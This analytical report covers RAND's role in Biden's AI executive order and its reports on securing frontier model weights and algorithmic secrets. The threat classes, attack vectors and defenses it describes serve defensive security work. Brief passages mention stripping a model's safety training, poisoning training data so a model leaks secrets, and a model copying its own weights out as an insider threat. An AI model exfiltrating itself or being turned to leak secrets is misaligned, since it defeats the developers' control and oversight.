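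RAND's choice of advice still mattered. Outsiders don't know whether officials asked for help with a threshold, having already accepted that there should be one, or asked how to handle dangerous AI, which would have left the most important decision to RAND.

### Donors and companies

Cruz attributed RAND's role to money and personal connections. He pointed to Open Philanthropy's $16 million in AI gifts to RAND in 2023, a figure that matches the grantmaker's announcements. He noted that Matheny sat on the board of the Horizon Institute, which Open Philanthropy also funds.

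Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. But Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He moved his stake to his charity only in 2025, when it was reportedly worth about $500 million. So when Biden signed the order, the main donor behind RAND's AI work had a personal financial interest in a company the order would affect.

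The Washington Examiner also obtained documents about Matheny's time in the White House. He had brought in Benjamin Buchanan, a colleague from Georgetown's CSET, under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. These events took place before Matheny joined RAND, so they are better evidence of how small this circle was than of who wrote section 4.

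One way to look for Open Philanthropy's influence on the order is to compare it with what Muehlhauser, one of its officers, proposed in April. The order includes a version of his chip-tracking proposal and requires reports on security, but it doesn't require a license. If Open Philanthropy was steering the order through RAND, only the milder half of Muehlhauser's proposals was adopted.

Cruz also argued that the order protected established AI companies. On its face, the order did the opposite, because its reporting duties fell on whoever trained the largest models, and those were the leading companies. Cruz described section 4 as covering every company that develops or even considers developing an AI model, but a startup far below 10^26 operations had nothing to report under the thresholds. His argument is stronger for companies trying to catch up with the leaders, which would have to build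 a reporting system that the leaders could more easily afford. Even so, a few reports cost little compared with a training run of that size. Alstott's independent assessments, which the order left out, would have been a much bigger obstacle to newcomers.

### Matheny and Anthropic's trust

Cruz wrote in September 2024 that Matheny was "one of five members" of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a special class of Anthropic stock that lets it choose some of the company's directors, and eventually most of them. Trustees must have no financial interest in the company. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Anthropic announcement Cruz cites, lists Matheny first among the initial trustees.

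But Matheny had left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust nine months before Cruz wrote, so the letter's claim was out of date. He stepped down in December 2023 "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work, according to a later Anthropic page quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers.

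Cruz could have made a stronger point with the right dates. The letter dates Anthropic's announcement to 19 September 2023, the day Alstott testified, so Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic while RAND staff were helping with an order that would regulate it. He had no shares in the company, and RAND says he took no part in the drafting, but a trustee who helps choose a company's directors has reason to want that company to do well. In explaining his departure in December, Anthropic accepted that the two roles could conflict, and a conflict was no less likely in October, when the order was issued.

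Cruz's letter also names Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. So when Biden signed the order, people connected with RAND sat on the boards of two of the companies most likely to cross its threshold. Muehlhauser later left Anthropic's board to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*.

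Much of Cruz's letter is about speech. He saw the order as an attempt to control it, and cited RAND studies of misinformation and two Homeland Security contracts for such work. That research was different from Alstott's, whose six recommendations don't mention speech. The order covers labeling AI-generated content, but Cruz offered no specific evidence that RAND wrote that part.

### Distant risks and the grants from NIST

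Another criticism was that RAND and its donors directed the government's attention to speculative catastrophes. An unnamed former Defense Department official told Fox News that Matheny's circle was really worried about a superintelligent model taking over the world, and that he had deliberately placed people who shared this worry in government and among its contractors. The claim about his motives comes from this one source, but in a 2017 speech to effective altruists, Matheny did encourage them to take government jobs and said that even fairly junior officials could have great influence. RAND's spokesperson replied that he wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service and valued a wide range of views. The spokesperson also said that treating AI as an "existential threat" was "not the lens" through which RAND studied it.

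Section 4.2 partly supports the critics. The tests that companies had to report concerned weapons, hacking, influence over events and self-replication, but not discrimination, the harm that civil rights groups worried about most. Other parts of the order cover discrimination, jobs and privacy, so the order as a whole did not neglect these subjects in favor of catastrophic risk, though the compulsory reporting focused on it.

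Experts disagreed about the most concrete of these dangers, AI's use in biological attacks. Alstott told the senators in written testimony that existing AI could already help non-state groups cause pandemics through such attacks. When Hassan asked about it, he said that RAND was still working out how large the risk was and had not finished an experiment comparing teams with and without AI. His written claim was firmer than the evidence he could cite. Dewey Murdick, who ran CSET after Matheny, told the same hearing that the information barrier to making dangerous pathogens was already extremely low, so chatbots might change less than people feared. He gave higher priority to screening DNA orders, which Alstott also supported. The order was more cautious than Alstott's testimony. It told Homeland Security to evaluate the danger and the Defense Department to commission a study from the National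 Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine.

Leaders of the House Science Committee objected to the quality of AI safety research. On 14 December 2023 the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to the director of NIST with four subcommittee leaders, two from each party. NIST was setting up an AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would pay outside groups for research. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (Office of Valerie Foushee, 2023) quotes the letter as saying that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and reports its complaint that they had not improved through criticism from subject experts. The members asked NIST to choose recipients openly and on scientific merit, and to brief them on its plans.

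The letter arose from concern about how NIST planned to award grants. *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), an anonymous repost of a news story, cites Lucas's spokeswoman as saying that NIST told committee staff on 2 November that it planned grants to two outside groups, with no sign of a competition. NIST did not mention the plan at a public meeting or a staff briefing held afterwards. The spokeswoman would not confirm or deny that RAND was one of the groups.

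The members had also cited a RAND report in their letter. RAND's representative answered that the report had gone through the same quality checks as all RAND reports, including peer review, and that the studies it cited had also been peer reviewed. This is a fair answer to a charge of carelessness, but it doesn't fully answer a charge of being self-referential, because reviewers who share a field's assumptions can approve each other's work for years. The committee's remedy, open competition for grants, would have helped with that and let RAND show that its research could win on merit. Unlike Cruz's letter, the members' letter was bipartisan and did not accuse anyone of acting for a donor.

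### Revocation

In April 2024, Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra wrote in a RAND paper on AI and false information that a new president could overturn the executive order, and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. Cruz quoted this passage as evidence that RAND wanted to entrench the order's approach. Congress did not turn the reporting requirements into law, so the duty to report models above 10^26 operations ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, within days of returning to office. Goldman (2026) reported in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that by May 2026 the Trump administration was close to adopting many of the policies it had opposed.

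## The 2024 report on protecting model weights from theft

While Biden's order was in force, companies training the largest models had to tell the government how they protected the weights. Neither officials nor the companies had a common scale for judging that protection until RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* supplied one in May 2024, with five security levels, each corresponding to a class of attacker. Sella Nevo, now the director of CAST, was the lead author. His co-authors included Jeff Alstott, who had asked the Senate for security requirements on frontier models eight months earlier.

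### How the question reached RAND

People in the AI safety community had worried about theft for years before RAND studied it. In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser, who both worked at Open Philanthropy, published a forum post urging people who wanted to prevent global catastrophes to consider careers in information security. They expected states and others to attack leading AI projects with growing skill. A thief might deploy very powerful AI before anyone else and with less care, and the attacks could also worsen an AI race, leaving too little time for safety research. Open Philanthropy had itself been looking for a security expert to help its grantees since February 2018 and hadn't found one.

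One job they had in mind for such experts was threat modeling, which means working out who would probably attack, what the attackers could do, how they might get in and what they would most want to take. Nevo's team did almost exactly this for AI companies five years later.

Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim returned to the subject in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where they named protecting AI companies from states as one of the big problems information security could help solve. Ladish knew this goal was far off, because he and one colleague, both part-time, were Anthropic's whole security team. He recalled this in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish 2024), the text of a February 2024 talk to effective altruists. By then the team had a few dozen people.

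Interest grew quickly in 2023. *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023) appeared in April, the same month as Muehlhauser's policy list and Open Philanthropy's first AI gift to RAND. It was published by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good through their careers, and it ranked the field among the highest-impact paths the organization had researched. In August, RAND's *To Regulate AI, Start with the Supply Chain* (2023), a newsletter for policymakers, reported that a Meta model had already leaked. In October, RAND published an interim report of about ten pages by Nevo, Alstott, Jason Matheny and two other researchers. Ladish told his audience the report was the most exciting thing he had seen that year.

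Zabel and Muehlhauser were mostly worried about who would deploy transformative AI first and how careful they would be. RAND (2024) started instead from things security officials already accept: the weights are expensive intellectual property, states steal such things, and future models may matter for national security. Nevo's team did urge companies to start investing at once in case AI advanced rapidly, but a reader who thinks transformative AI is decades away can still agree with most of the report. That was probably the main advantage of this framing.

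### Why weights and not data or design

Nevo's team focused on the weights rather than an AI company's other secrets, such as its training data, source code and model architecture, because the weights contain the results of all the expensive work of building a model. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who gets the weights avoids those costs and can run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

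The thief also escapes the developer's controls, as Nevo explained to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode. A company can watch for misuse of its API but not of a copy that someone runs on their own machines, and further training can stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. There is good evidence for the last claim. Ladish reported that his research group had stripped the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars.

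Weights are also easier to guard than a model's architecture or training data. Many engineers need to know the architecture and can carry it in their heads. Developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from companies that also sell it to others. But the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and most people who work with the model never need to read the whole file. Copying a single terabyte at a steady megabyte per second takes more than eleven days, which gives a security team time to notice.

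The report's focus on weights leaves other valuable secrets with less attention. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a group trying to make RAND's highest security level achievable, argued in *Security* (2025) that algorithmic secrets are much harder to protect, because a few lines of code can be enough to speed up a rival's research. A rival state with plenty of chips might prefer those lines to a finished model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) later applied the five-level approach to algorithmic secrets.

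### Five classes of attacker and 38 ways in

Nevo's team interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six came from national security agencies and six from the security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier AI organizations, and two specialized in insider threats. (The report's conclusion gives the total as 31, but the groups add up to 32.) The team also drew on academic papers, government guidance, commercial security reports and news coverage.

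With the experts' help, the team defined five classes of operational capacity, based on roughly how many people and how much time and money an operation has.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
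| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state agencies, in standard operations | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders are an exception to these figures. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate but already has access to the systems the syndicate is trying to reach.

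The classes describe operations rather than the organizations that run them. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. The same intelligence agency can therefore mount an OC4 attack on one company and an OC5 attack on another, depending on how much it wants each company's model weights.

The team then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. They range from tricking an employee into giving up a password to a military takeover of the building. Four categories cover ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software flaws and stealing credentials. The rest cover attacks specific to AI, physical break-ins, compromised suppliers, unusual routes such as eavesdropping on isolated systems, and bribing, pressuring or planting people. The list also includes model distillation,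 Muehlhauser's worry about customers who train a copy on an API's answers.

Each attack vector on the list had to meet one of three conditions: the team found evidence that someone had used it successfully, most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or several experts testified to real cases that were not public. Attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38. Readers can check those cases in the report's appendix, except for the few that are not public, for which they have to rely on unnamed experts.

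### How a score becomes a defense

The team scored the feasibility of each attack vector for each class of attacker from 1 to 5. Experts first made their own estimates. The team then showed them tentative scores and asked for corrections, and finally held workshops where experts debated the scores.

Each score is a rough probability that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. A 1 means up to a 20 percent chance, a 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to a 5, which means more than 80 percent. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if several more steps remain.

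RAND uses these scores to help assign defenses to security levels. A defense against a given attack vector goes into the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that vector. For example, RAND scores bribery at 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. An amateur or a lone professional has at most a 20 percent chance of gaining anything from a bribe, but a crime syndicate has a 60 to 80 percent chance. Defenses against bribery therefore begin at SL3, where RAND places programs to detect insider threats, tight limits on who can use the weights, and a requirement that more than one person approve sensitive actions.

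The rule puts ten of the 38 vectors at SL1, five at SL2, fourteen at SL3, eight at SL4 and one, military takeover, at SL5. Moving up to SL3 means dealing with more new kinds of attack than any other step. The rule does little to distinguish SL5 from SL4, since it adds only military takeover, which no company could fight off alone. The other difference between the two is that state attackers succeed more often with the same methods when they try harder. For example, the score for planting a job candidate in the company rises from 3 at OC4 to 5 at OC5. RAND acknowledges that it used the rule only as a starting point and settled the content of the levels through repeated consultation rather than a strict formula.

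RAND counts eight vectors in the text as feasible only for OC4 or OC5, but its table of scores shows nine, and its summary of key findings puts the number feasible for states but not for others at about a dozen. The eight probably leave out military takeover. These differences don't affect the recommendations much, but they suggest that the scores were still changing late in the writing.

### What each level adds

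Each security level includes everything in the levels below it. The team considered five settings: training, research on finished models, a company's internal use, public access through an API, and installations that another organization runs on its own premises.

- SL1 can probably stop amateurs. It consists of things that a competent company does anyway, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, updating software, keeping access logs and giving new staff basic training.
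- SL2 can probably stop most professionals who are looking for easy targets. The company applies current industry practice everywhere, with no gaps. It keeps weights on servers and never on laptops, encrypts them whenever they move, brings in outside reviewers and rewards people who report flaws.
- SL3 can probably stop crime syndicates and insiders. The company gathers its copies of the weights in a few places and lets staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult. It also looks for unusual behavior, pays elite outside teams to attack it, and has two independent layers of security in case one fails.
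- SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by leading state agencies. At critical points the company stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware. It isolates the stored weights, uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave, and adopts confidential computing, in which chips keep data protected even while they process it. It vets its investors and has four independent layers.
- SL5 is for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Except when the model is in use for customers, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection. Nobody has unsupervised access, protection matches what the US government requires for top secret intelligence, and there are eight independent layers.

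RAND defines each of the first four security levels as a system that "can likely thwart" its attackers, but says only that SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. Nobody could achieve SL5 when RAND wrote the report, and RAND expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

RAND notes that SL2 doesn't cover insiders, who are one of the biggest risks to a company at that stage. A company can therefore truthfully claim SL2 while having little to stop an employee from stealing its model.

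### What the experts agreed and disagreed about

The experts agreed more about weak attackers than about strong ones. Their estimates for OC1 to OC3 were fairly close, and they largely settled on the same measures for SL1 and SL2. For SL3, some wanted slightly more and others slightly less. For OC4 and OC5, their estimates differed widely. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, including the best-resourced states, while others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation.

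Estimates varied much more for physical attacks, supply chain attacks and recruited staff than for ordinary hacking. Side channels, which are information that a computer gives away through physical effects such as its electricity use or noise, were among the most disputed. RAND's moderate scores for these attacks, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5, are a compromise between people with very different views. Another dispute was about whether attackers have large stocks of zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about.

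Some of this disagreement may come from secrecy. Many of the national security experts told the team that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew about had never become public. People without clearances mainly see attacks that were detected and disclosed, so they would naturally give lower estimates. A workshop can't fully settle the dispute because the people with the best evidence can't share it. Partly because of this secrecy, RAND warned that its scores might be too low.

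The experts largely agreed that insiders were a major risk that deserved a lot of effort. They disagreed on how far companies should cut the number of people with access to the weights. Some insisted that security was impossible unless the number fell drastically, for example to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a calculation that supports the stricter side. Suppose a company gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98 percent confident that each one would never leak them. If the employees act independently, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, which leaves a nearly two-thirds chance of a leak.

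The conclusion depends heavily on the 98 percent, which is an illustrative figure, not a measured rate. At 99.9 percent, the chance of a leak from the same 50 people is about 5 percent. But the risk grows with every person who has access, and few chief executives could honestly claim 99.9 percent confidence in each of 50 people whom someone might bribe or threaten. RAND proposed a compromise in which many people can use the weights, but only through interfaces that make copying hard, so the number of users matters less.

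The experts also argued heatedly about limiting how much data can leave any system that holds the weights. Supporters saw this as an extremely useful defense that would barely affect legitimate use, while opponents thought it would be ineffective and cripple legitimate use. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were generally those that would slow researchers down. The experts overwhelmingly agreed on the value of well-built basic security and confidential computing, though confidential computing was not yet ready for everyday use in 2024.

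### Who helped and who paid

Some of the 32 experts did not let RAND name them. Those named include Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, who are well known for their work on aligning AI with human intentions; Jason Clinton, who led Anthropic's security team; and Chris Inglis and Anne Neuberger, who had held senior White House posts on cybersecurity. RAND notes that not everyone it consulted supports all of its conclusions.

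Those thanked separately for editing, reviewing and "strategic thinking" include Matheny, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and Heim, who had written the 2022 forum post with Ladish. In 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI*, Karnofsky discusses why the future of humanity could depend on information security. The formal peer reviewers were Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security and Michael Vermeer of RAND.

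The Meselson Center did the work, and RAND says "gifts from RAND supporters" paid for it. RAND doesn't name the supporters here, and readers would need to know who Karnofsky is to see any connection with Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy and people close to it had a lot to do with RAND's decision to study how to protect model weights. They probably had much less effect on its recommendations, since most of the measures come from established security practice and security professionals. Muehlhauser had proposed legal requirements, but RAND advised companies and left government rules out of scope. People outside this group had the clearest commercial interest. Fourteen of the 32 experts worked at the companies that would have to pay for these measures. Co-author Dan Lahav was at Pattern Labs and now heads an AI security company, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. A company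 like his gains if AI developers take demanding security levels seriously.

### How AI companies used the levels

RAND and the companies influenced each other. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, a month before RAND's interim report, and OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Both commit the company to stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Such policies often define their steps by the kind of attacker the company should be able to stop, but RAND found that they had no concrete plans for the security measures. It designed its security levels partly to fill that gap, and offered them as a rough blueprint for companies developing their policies.

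The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's security levels directly, recommending security roughly in line with SL2 for some dangerous capabilities and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. Anthropic kept its own numbering. It said in 2025 that the protections for its third safety level were meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not states that specifically targeted the company. The attackers these protections were meant to stop are close to RAND's OC3.

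The vocabulary also spread among people who work on AI safety. In February 2024, Ladish asked his audience who had heard of AI safety levels, Anthropic's term, and nearly everyone raised a hand. Far fewer had heard of security levels. In May 2025, Thiergart began a talk by assuming that most of her listeners had read the RAND report.

Companies can use the report's terms much more easily than they can meet its security standards. Ladish's informed guess in early 2024 was that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most were just finishing SL2 and working toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some still well below that. Neither had audited the companies, and Ladish had left Anthropic in 2022. If both were roughly right, companies made little progress on security in fifteen months while their models became much more capable.

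RAND didn't rate any company, and it states that the levels are not a standard or a compliance regime. A company that says its security is in line with SL3 is therefore mostly relying on its own assessment. Two companies could make the same claim with quite different protections, because RAND expects each one to adapt the measures to its own circumstances. This is reasonable advice for a security team, but it makes it harder for outsiders to use the levels to compare companies, which was one of the uses RAND intended.

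### Weaknesses of the scale

The scores look more precise than they are. RAND describes each one as a center of mass of expert opinion, not a true average. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on estimates they thought were wrong, so an expert who didn't comment on a score might have agreed with it or had no idea. The table gives one number per cell, without showing how many experts supported it or how widely they differed. This hardly matters for phishing, but for side channels the spread of opinion is more informative than the score.

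The report is also inconsistent about which attacker the scores describe. In a note under the table, the attacker is an arbitrary member of the class, but in a box on the next page, it is the member most capable of that particular attack. The difference is large for OC3, which includes both a hacker gang with no access and a senior researcher with extensive access. The score of 4 for bribery might be about right for the best-placed member of that class but far too high for a typical one.

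The threshold also leaves attackers a substantial chance of success. A score of 1 covers any chance up to 20 percent, and only for a single attempt. If an attack has a 5 percent chance of success and ten separate groups try it, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 percent. RAND warns that repeated attempts raise the total risk, but its rule for placing defenses doesn't account for them.

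Another problem is that RAND ranks the classes on a single scale, where each class by definition can do everything the classes below it can. Real attackers vary in more than one way. A company could have excellent protection against outside hackers and almost none against its own staff, and one number couldn't accurately describe that. RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates because stopping either costs about the same, though it acknowledges that the necessary measures only partly overlap. It therefore required both sets of measures at SL3, which is safe but gives a company no credit for doing well on only one of them.

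A single scale of five levels is easy for policymakers to remember, and a company's board can ask which level the company has reached. RAND could have scored security against each kind of threat separately, which would have been more accurate, but far fewer people would have used the results. A single scale also makes sense when thieves choose the easiest route, because strong locks don't make up for an employee who takes bribes. The lowest of the separate scores would then matter most, and a single level that requires every protection to be in place is close to that lowest score.

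All five classes of attacker consist of people, so a model that tries to copy its own weights to another computer doesn't fit any of them, although some defenses against insiders would hinder it too. Thiergart argued that companies should treat their own models as a new type of insider threat. This argument brings back safety researchers' earlier concern about loss of control, which mostly disappeared when the discussion turned to theft.

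According to Ladish, the interim report estimated that the research and development needed for SL5 could take up to five years, and he guessed that full protection might cost about a third of an AI company's budget. Any company would find it hard to spend that much on its own, because a competitor that spent less on security could spend more on its models. He concluded that commercial incentives might get companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but were very unlikely to get any to SL5, and that the government would have to help.

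Thiergart's SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people, was set up to give American companies the option of SL5 within three years. The obstacles she listed were that a large share of the companies' technical staff are foreign citizens, that US security clearances take too long, and that the strict compartments of classified programs would slow research badly. She also considered it an open question whether a company could keep serving a model to customers at SL5 at all. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that highly secure facilities for running models are possible with existing technology, though only for limited uses. The doubt about SL5 is therefore partly about whether a company can combine this level of security with a mass-market product.

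The lower security levels are worth having even if nobody can reach SL5 soon. They keep out criminals, terrorists and less determined states, and force the most capable states to spend more and take more risks. But they aren't enough for a plan that depends on keeping a dangerous model away from every government.

RAND's security levels don't cover open-weight models because there is no point in guarding weights that anyone can download. Open models also limit the benefit of securing closed ones. If an open model matches a closed one a year later, stealing the closed one gives the thief only about a year's advantage.

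Rodriguez asked Nevo whether stolen weights lose their value when better models come out. Nevo replied that theft might still give a country years of advantage, but that he was most concerned about someone using a model to do something terrible, and that a newer model doesn't make the stolen one less dangerous. That is right if the newer model is also closed. If an equally dangerous model is free to download, guarding the closed one prevents very little harm, whoever the attackers are.

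RAND thought developers should decide whether to publish a model's weights based on whether its risks justify controlling access. It considered assessing those risks a new field and didn't attempt it in this report. A company can use the five levels to see roughly what it would take to stop a given attacker, but it has to find out how much harm its model could do before it can choose a level.

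## The 2026 follow-up reports on security controls and data centers

RAND's 2024 security levels were a rough guide, not a standard. They lacked the specific requirements an engineer needs to build a system to SL3 and the contract wording a procurement officer needs to demand one. Three RAND reports published in July and August 2026 supply some of this detail. One turns SL3 into 262 controls, another describes data centers that would meet SL5, and a third extends the scale from model weights to the research ideas behind them. All three are independently initiated research by CAST.

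### SL3 as a list of federal controls

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) adapts 262 controls from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalog of security and privacy controls, to protect weights against crime syndicates and insiders.

Each control in the catalog has a number, a short requirement and often a blank that the organization fills in. Control AC-3(2), for example, requires an organization to "enforce dual authorization" for whichever commands it specifies, so nobody can carry them out without a second person's approval. In 2024 RAND recommended much the same thing at SL3, as a defense against bribery. A company could follow that advice in many ways, including some that a determined insider could easily get around. But if a contract cites the control and fills in the blank with, say, every command that copies model weights, an auditor can ask to see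 the second approval for each copy.

RAND's 262 controls address 31 attack vectors that it considers highly feasible. Under the 2024 scoring rule, 29 of the original 38 vectors required defenses at SL3 or below, so RAND has probably revised its scores or its list slightly since then.

Government readers already know the catalog. Federal contractors have to implement it under the Federal Acquisition Regulations and FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal use, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The Defense Department already asks the owners of its AI systems to tailor security controls to those systems. An agency that wanted a developer to meet SL3 could therefore put the list into a contract without defining new terms, and its assessors would know how to check most of the items. As with the 2024 report, the official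 signing the contract doesn't need a view on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

Lisa Thiergart's SL5 Task Force, which is separate from RAND, chose the same catalog for its own standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons: organizations with high security needs have used the catalog for years, they could easily adopt additions to it, and its format makes clear what SL5 requires beyond existing rules.

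The catalog has drawbacks too. A control is only as strong as what the company writes in the blank, so two companies could each implement all 262 and still have very different levels of security. A long list can lead a security team to spend its time on documentation. Companies also aren't required to adopt the list. RAND separately studied how regulators in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors get companies to follow security standards, and SL3 would need something similar if companies didn't adopt it voluntarily.

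### Why ideas are harder to contain than files

RAND's 2024 work did not cover research ideas, partly because weights are easier to guard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues addressed those ideas in July 2026. They define algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some improve training, some improve a model after its main training, and others make a finished model cheaper to run or more capable in use. These insights are valuable because they multiply what a given number of chips can do. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold efficiency gain each year.

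Someone who steals weights can use that one model immediately. A stolen idea helps only a thief who has the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but it then improves every model the thief trains afterwards. As an example of what algorithms can do, the team cites DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models came close to leading American ones with, by public accounts, about a tenth of the compute. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as the team acknowledges in a footnote, DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts put its hardware spending at well over $500 million.

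How easily an idea leaks depends mainly on how compact it is, how many people need it for their work, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. Weights are one enormous file stored in a few known places, while an idea can be in code, a design document, a slide and someone's memory at the same time. The transformer, the design behind most leading language models, is so compact that experts at RAND's workshop thought an idea like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. RAND's team found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to defend.

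The team lists 44 attack vectors. It took 38 from the 2024 report and added six that matter mainly because people can communicate ideas:

- former employees who take knowledge with them;
- elicitation, in which someone draws out secrets through ordinary conversation;
- surveillance from outside the workplace;
- surveillance from inside it;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later gives up secrets.

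The experts thought that even amateurs could succeed with several of the 44 routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. They worried most about human sources, including staff who accidentally reveal information at a conference. A company's own AI tools are another route, because a coding assistant with access to all of the company's code can show one team's work to another.

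The new scores aren't comparable with the 2024 scores, which were rough probabilities of success. This time, experts voted yes or no on whether each attack was feasible, and the team converted the votes to a five-point scale. The new scores therefore measure how many experts thought an attack was feasible rather than how likely it is to work. If every expert thought an attack had a 60 percent chance of success and voted yes, it would score a 5.

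### What compartmentalization costs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalization as the main defense, so that each person has only the knowledge they need. They define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker as before. Each level includes the protections from the weight security level of the same number and adds to them.

| Level | How the company divides its knowledge | What changes for researchers |
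|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No division yet | Very little |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it | Security training, managed phones, exit procedures |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords, access lists and their own confidentiality agreements | No personal devices or removable drives for AI research; monitoring for unusual behavior |
| ISL4 | Encryption and the operating system separate compartments, even from privileged users in other compartments | Strict rules on foreign travel, remote work only from approved places, reporting of relationships |
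| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | No remote work on protected ideas, further travel limits, living quarters on site |

Extending Sella Nevo's illustration of 50 employees who each have a 2 percent chance of leaking shows the benefit of compartments. If the company divides the 50 into five compartments of ten, the chance of at least one leak stays at nearly two-thirds. But each compartment has about an 18 percent chance of leaking, and if the leaks are independent, the chance that all five leak is about one in 5,000. Compartments therefore make it much harder for a thief to get everything, though they do little to prevent the first leak. They help much less if the thief wants only one compact idea, and the report's account of the transformer suggests that one idea can be worth a great deal.

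The controls restrict the research itself. AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas, which ISL5 forbids for the most sensitive work. The team expects companies to notice the constraints at ISL3, and expects ISL4 and ISL5 to change fundamentally how they operate. Most experts agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be a heavy burden, but they disagreed about whether the protection justified it. They also disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofed rooms. Most experts from the intelligence community considered these essential against states, but some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted this.

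The 20 experts were mostly security specialists. RAND counts only one with expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, so the people who would have to work under these rules had little say about how much the rules would slow their work. The team's judgment of the threats is therefore more reliable than its judgment of the slowdown.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer the levels only to companies that have already decided to keep something secret, and don't say which ideas a company should protect. They treat it as an open and contested question whether the world is better off if general improvements in AI spread widely. Securing weights is easier to defend on these grounds, since a developer that keeps a model closed has already chosen not to share it.

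### Buildings that could hold off a state

*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* covers only facilities used for inference, which means running finished models. Its proposed design for reaching SL5 relies on three techniques.

Partitioning divides a facility's systems into separate parts that can exchange data only through a few controlled channels. An attacker who breaks into the part that receives users' questions still has to get through one of these channels to reach the part that holds the weights.

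A data diode is a link that carries data in only one direction. Typically, the sending end has a light source and the receiving end has only a sensor, so no software flaw can make the link carry anything back. A model has to receive questions and send answers, so a facility needs links in both directions. A thief would try to use the outgoing link, which can carry disguised fragments of the model's weights as easily as answers. Diodes still help because they reduce the ways out to a few that a security team can watch and slow down.

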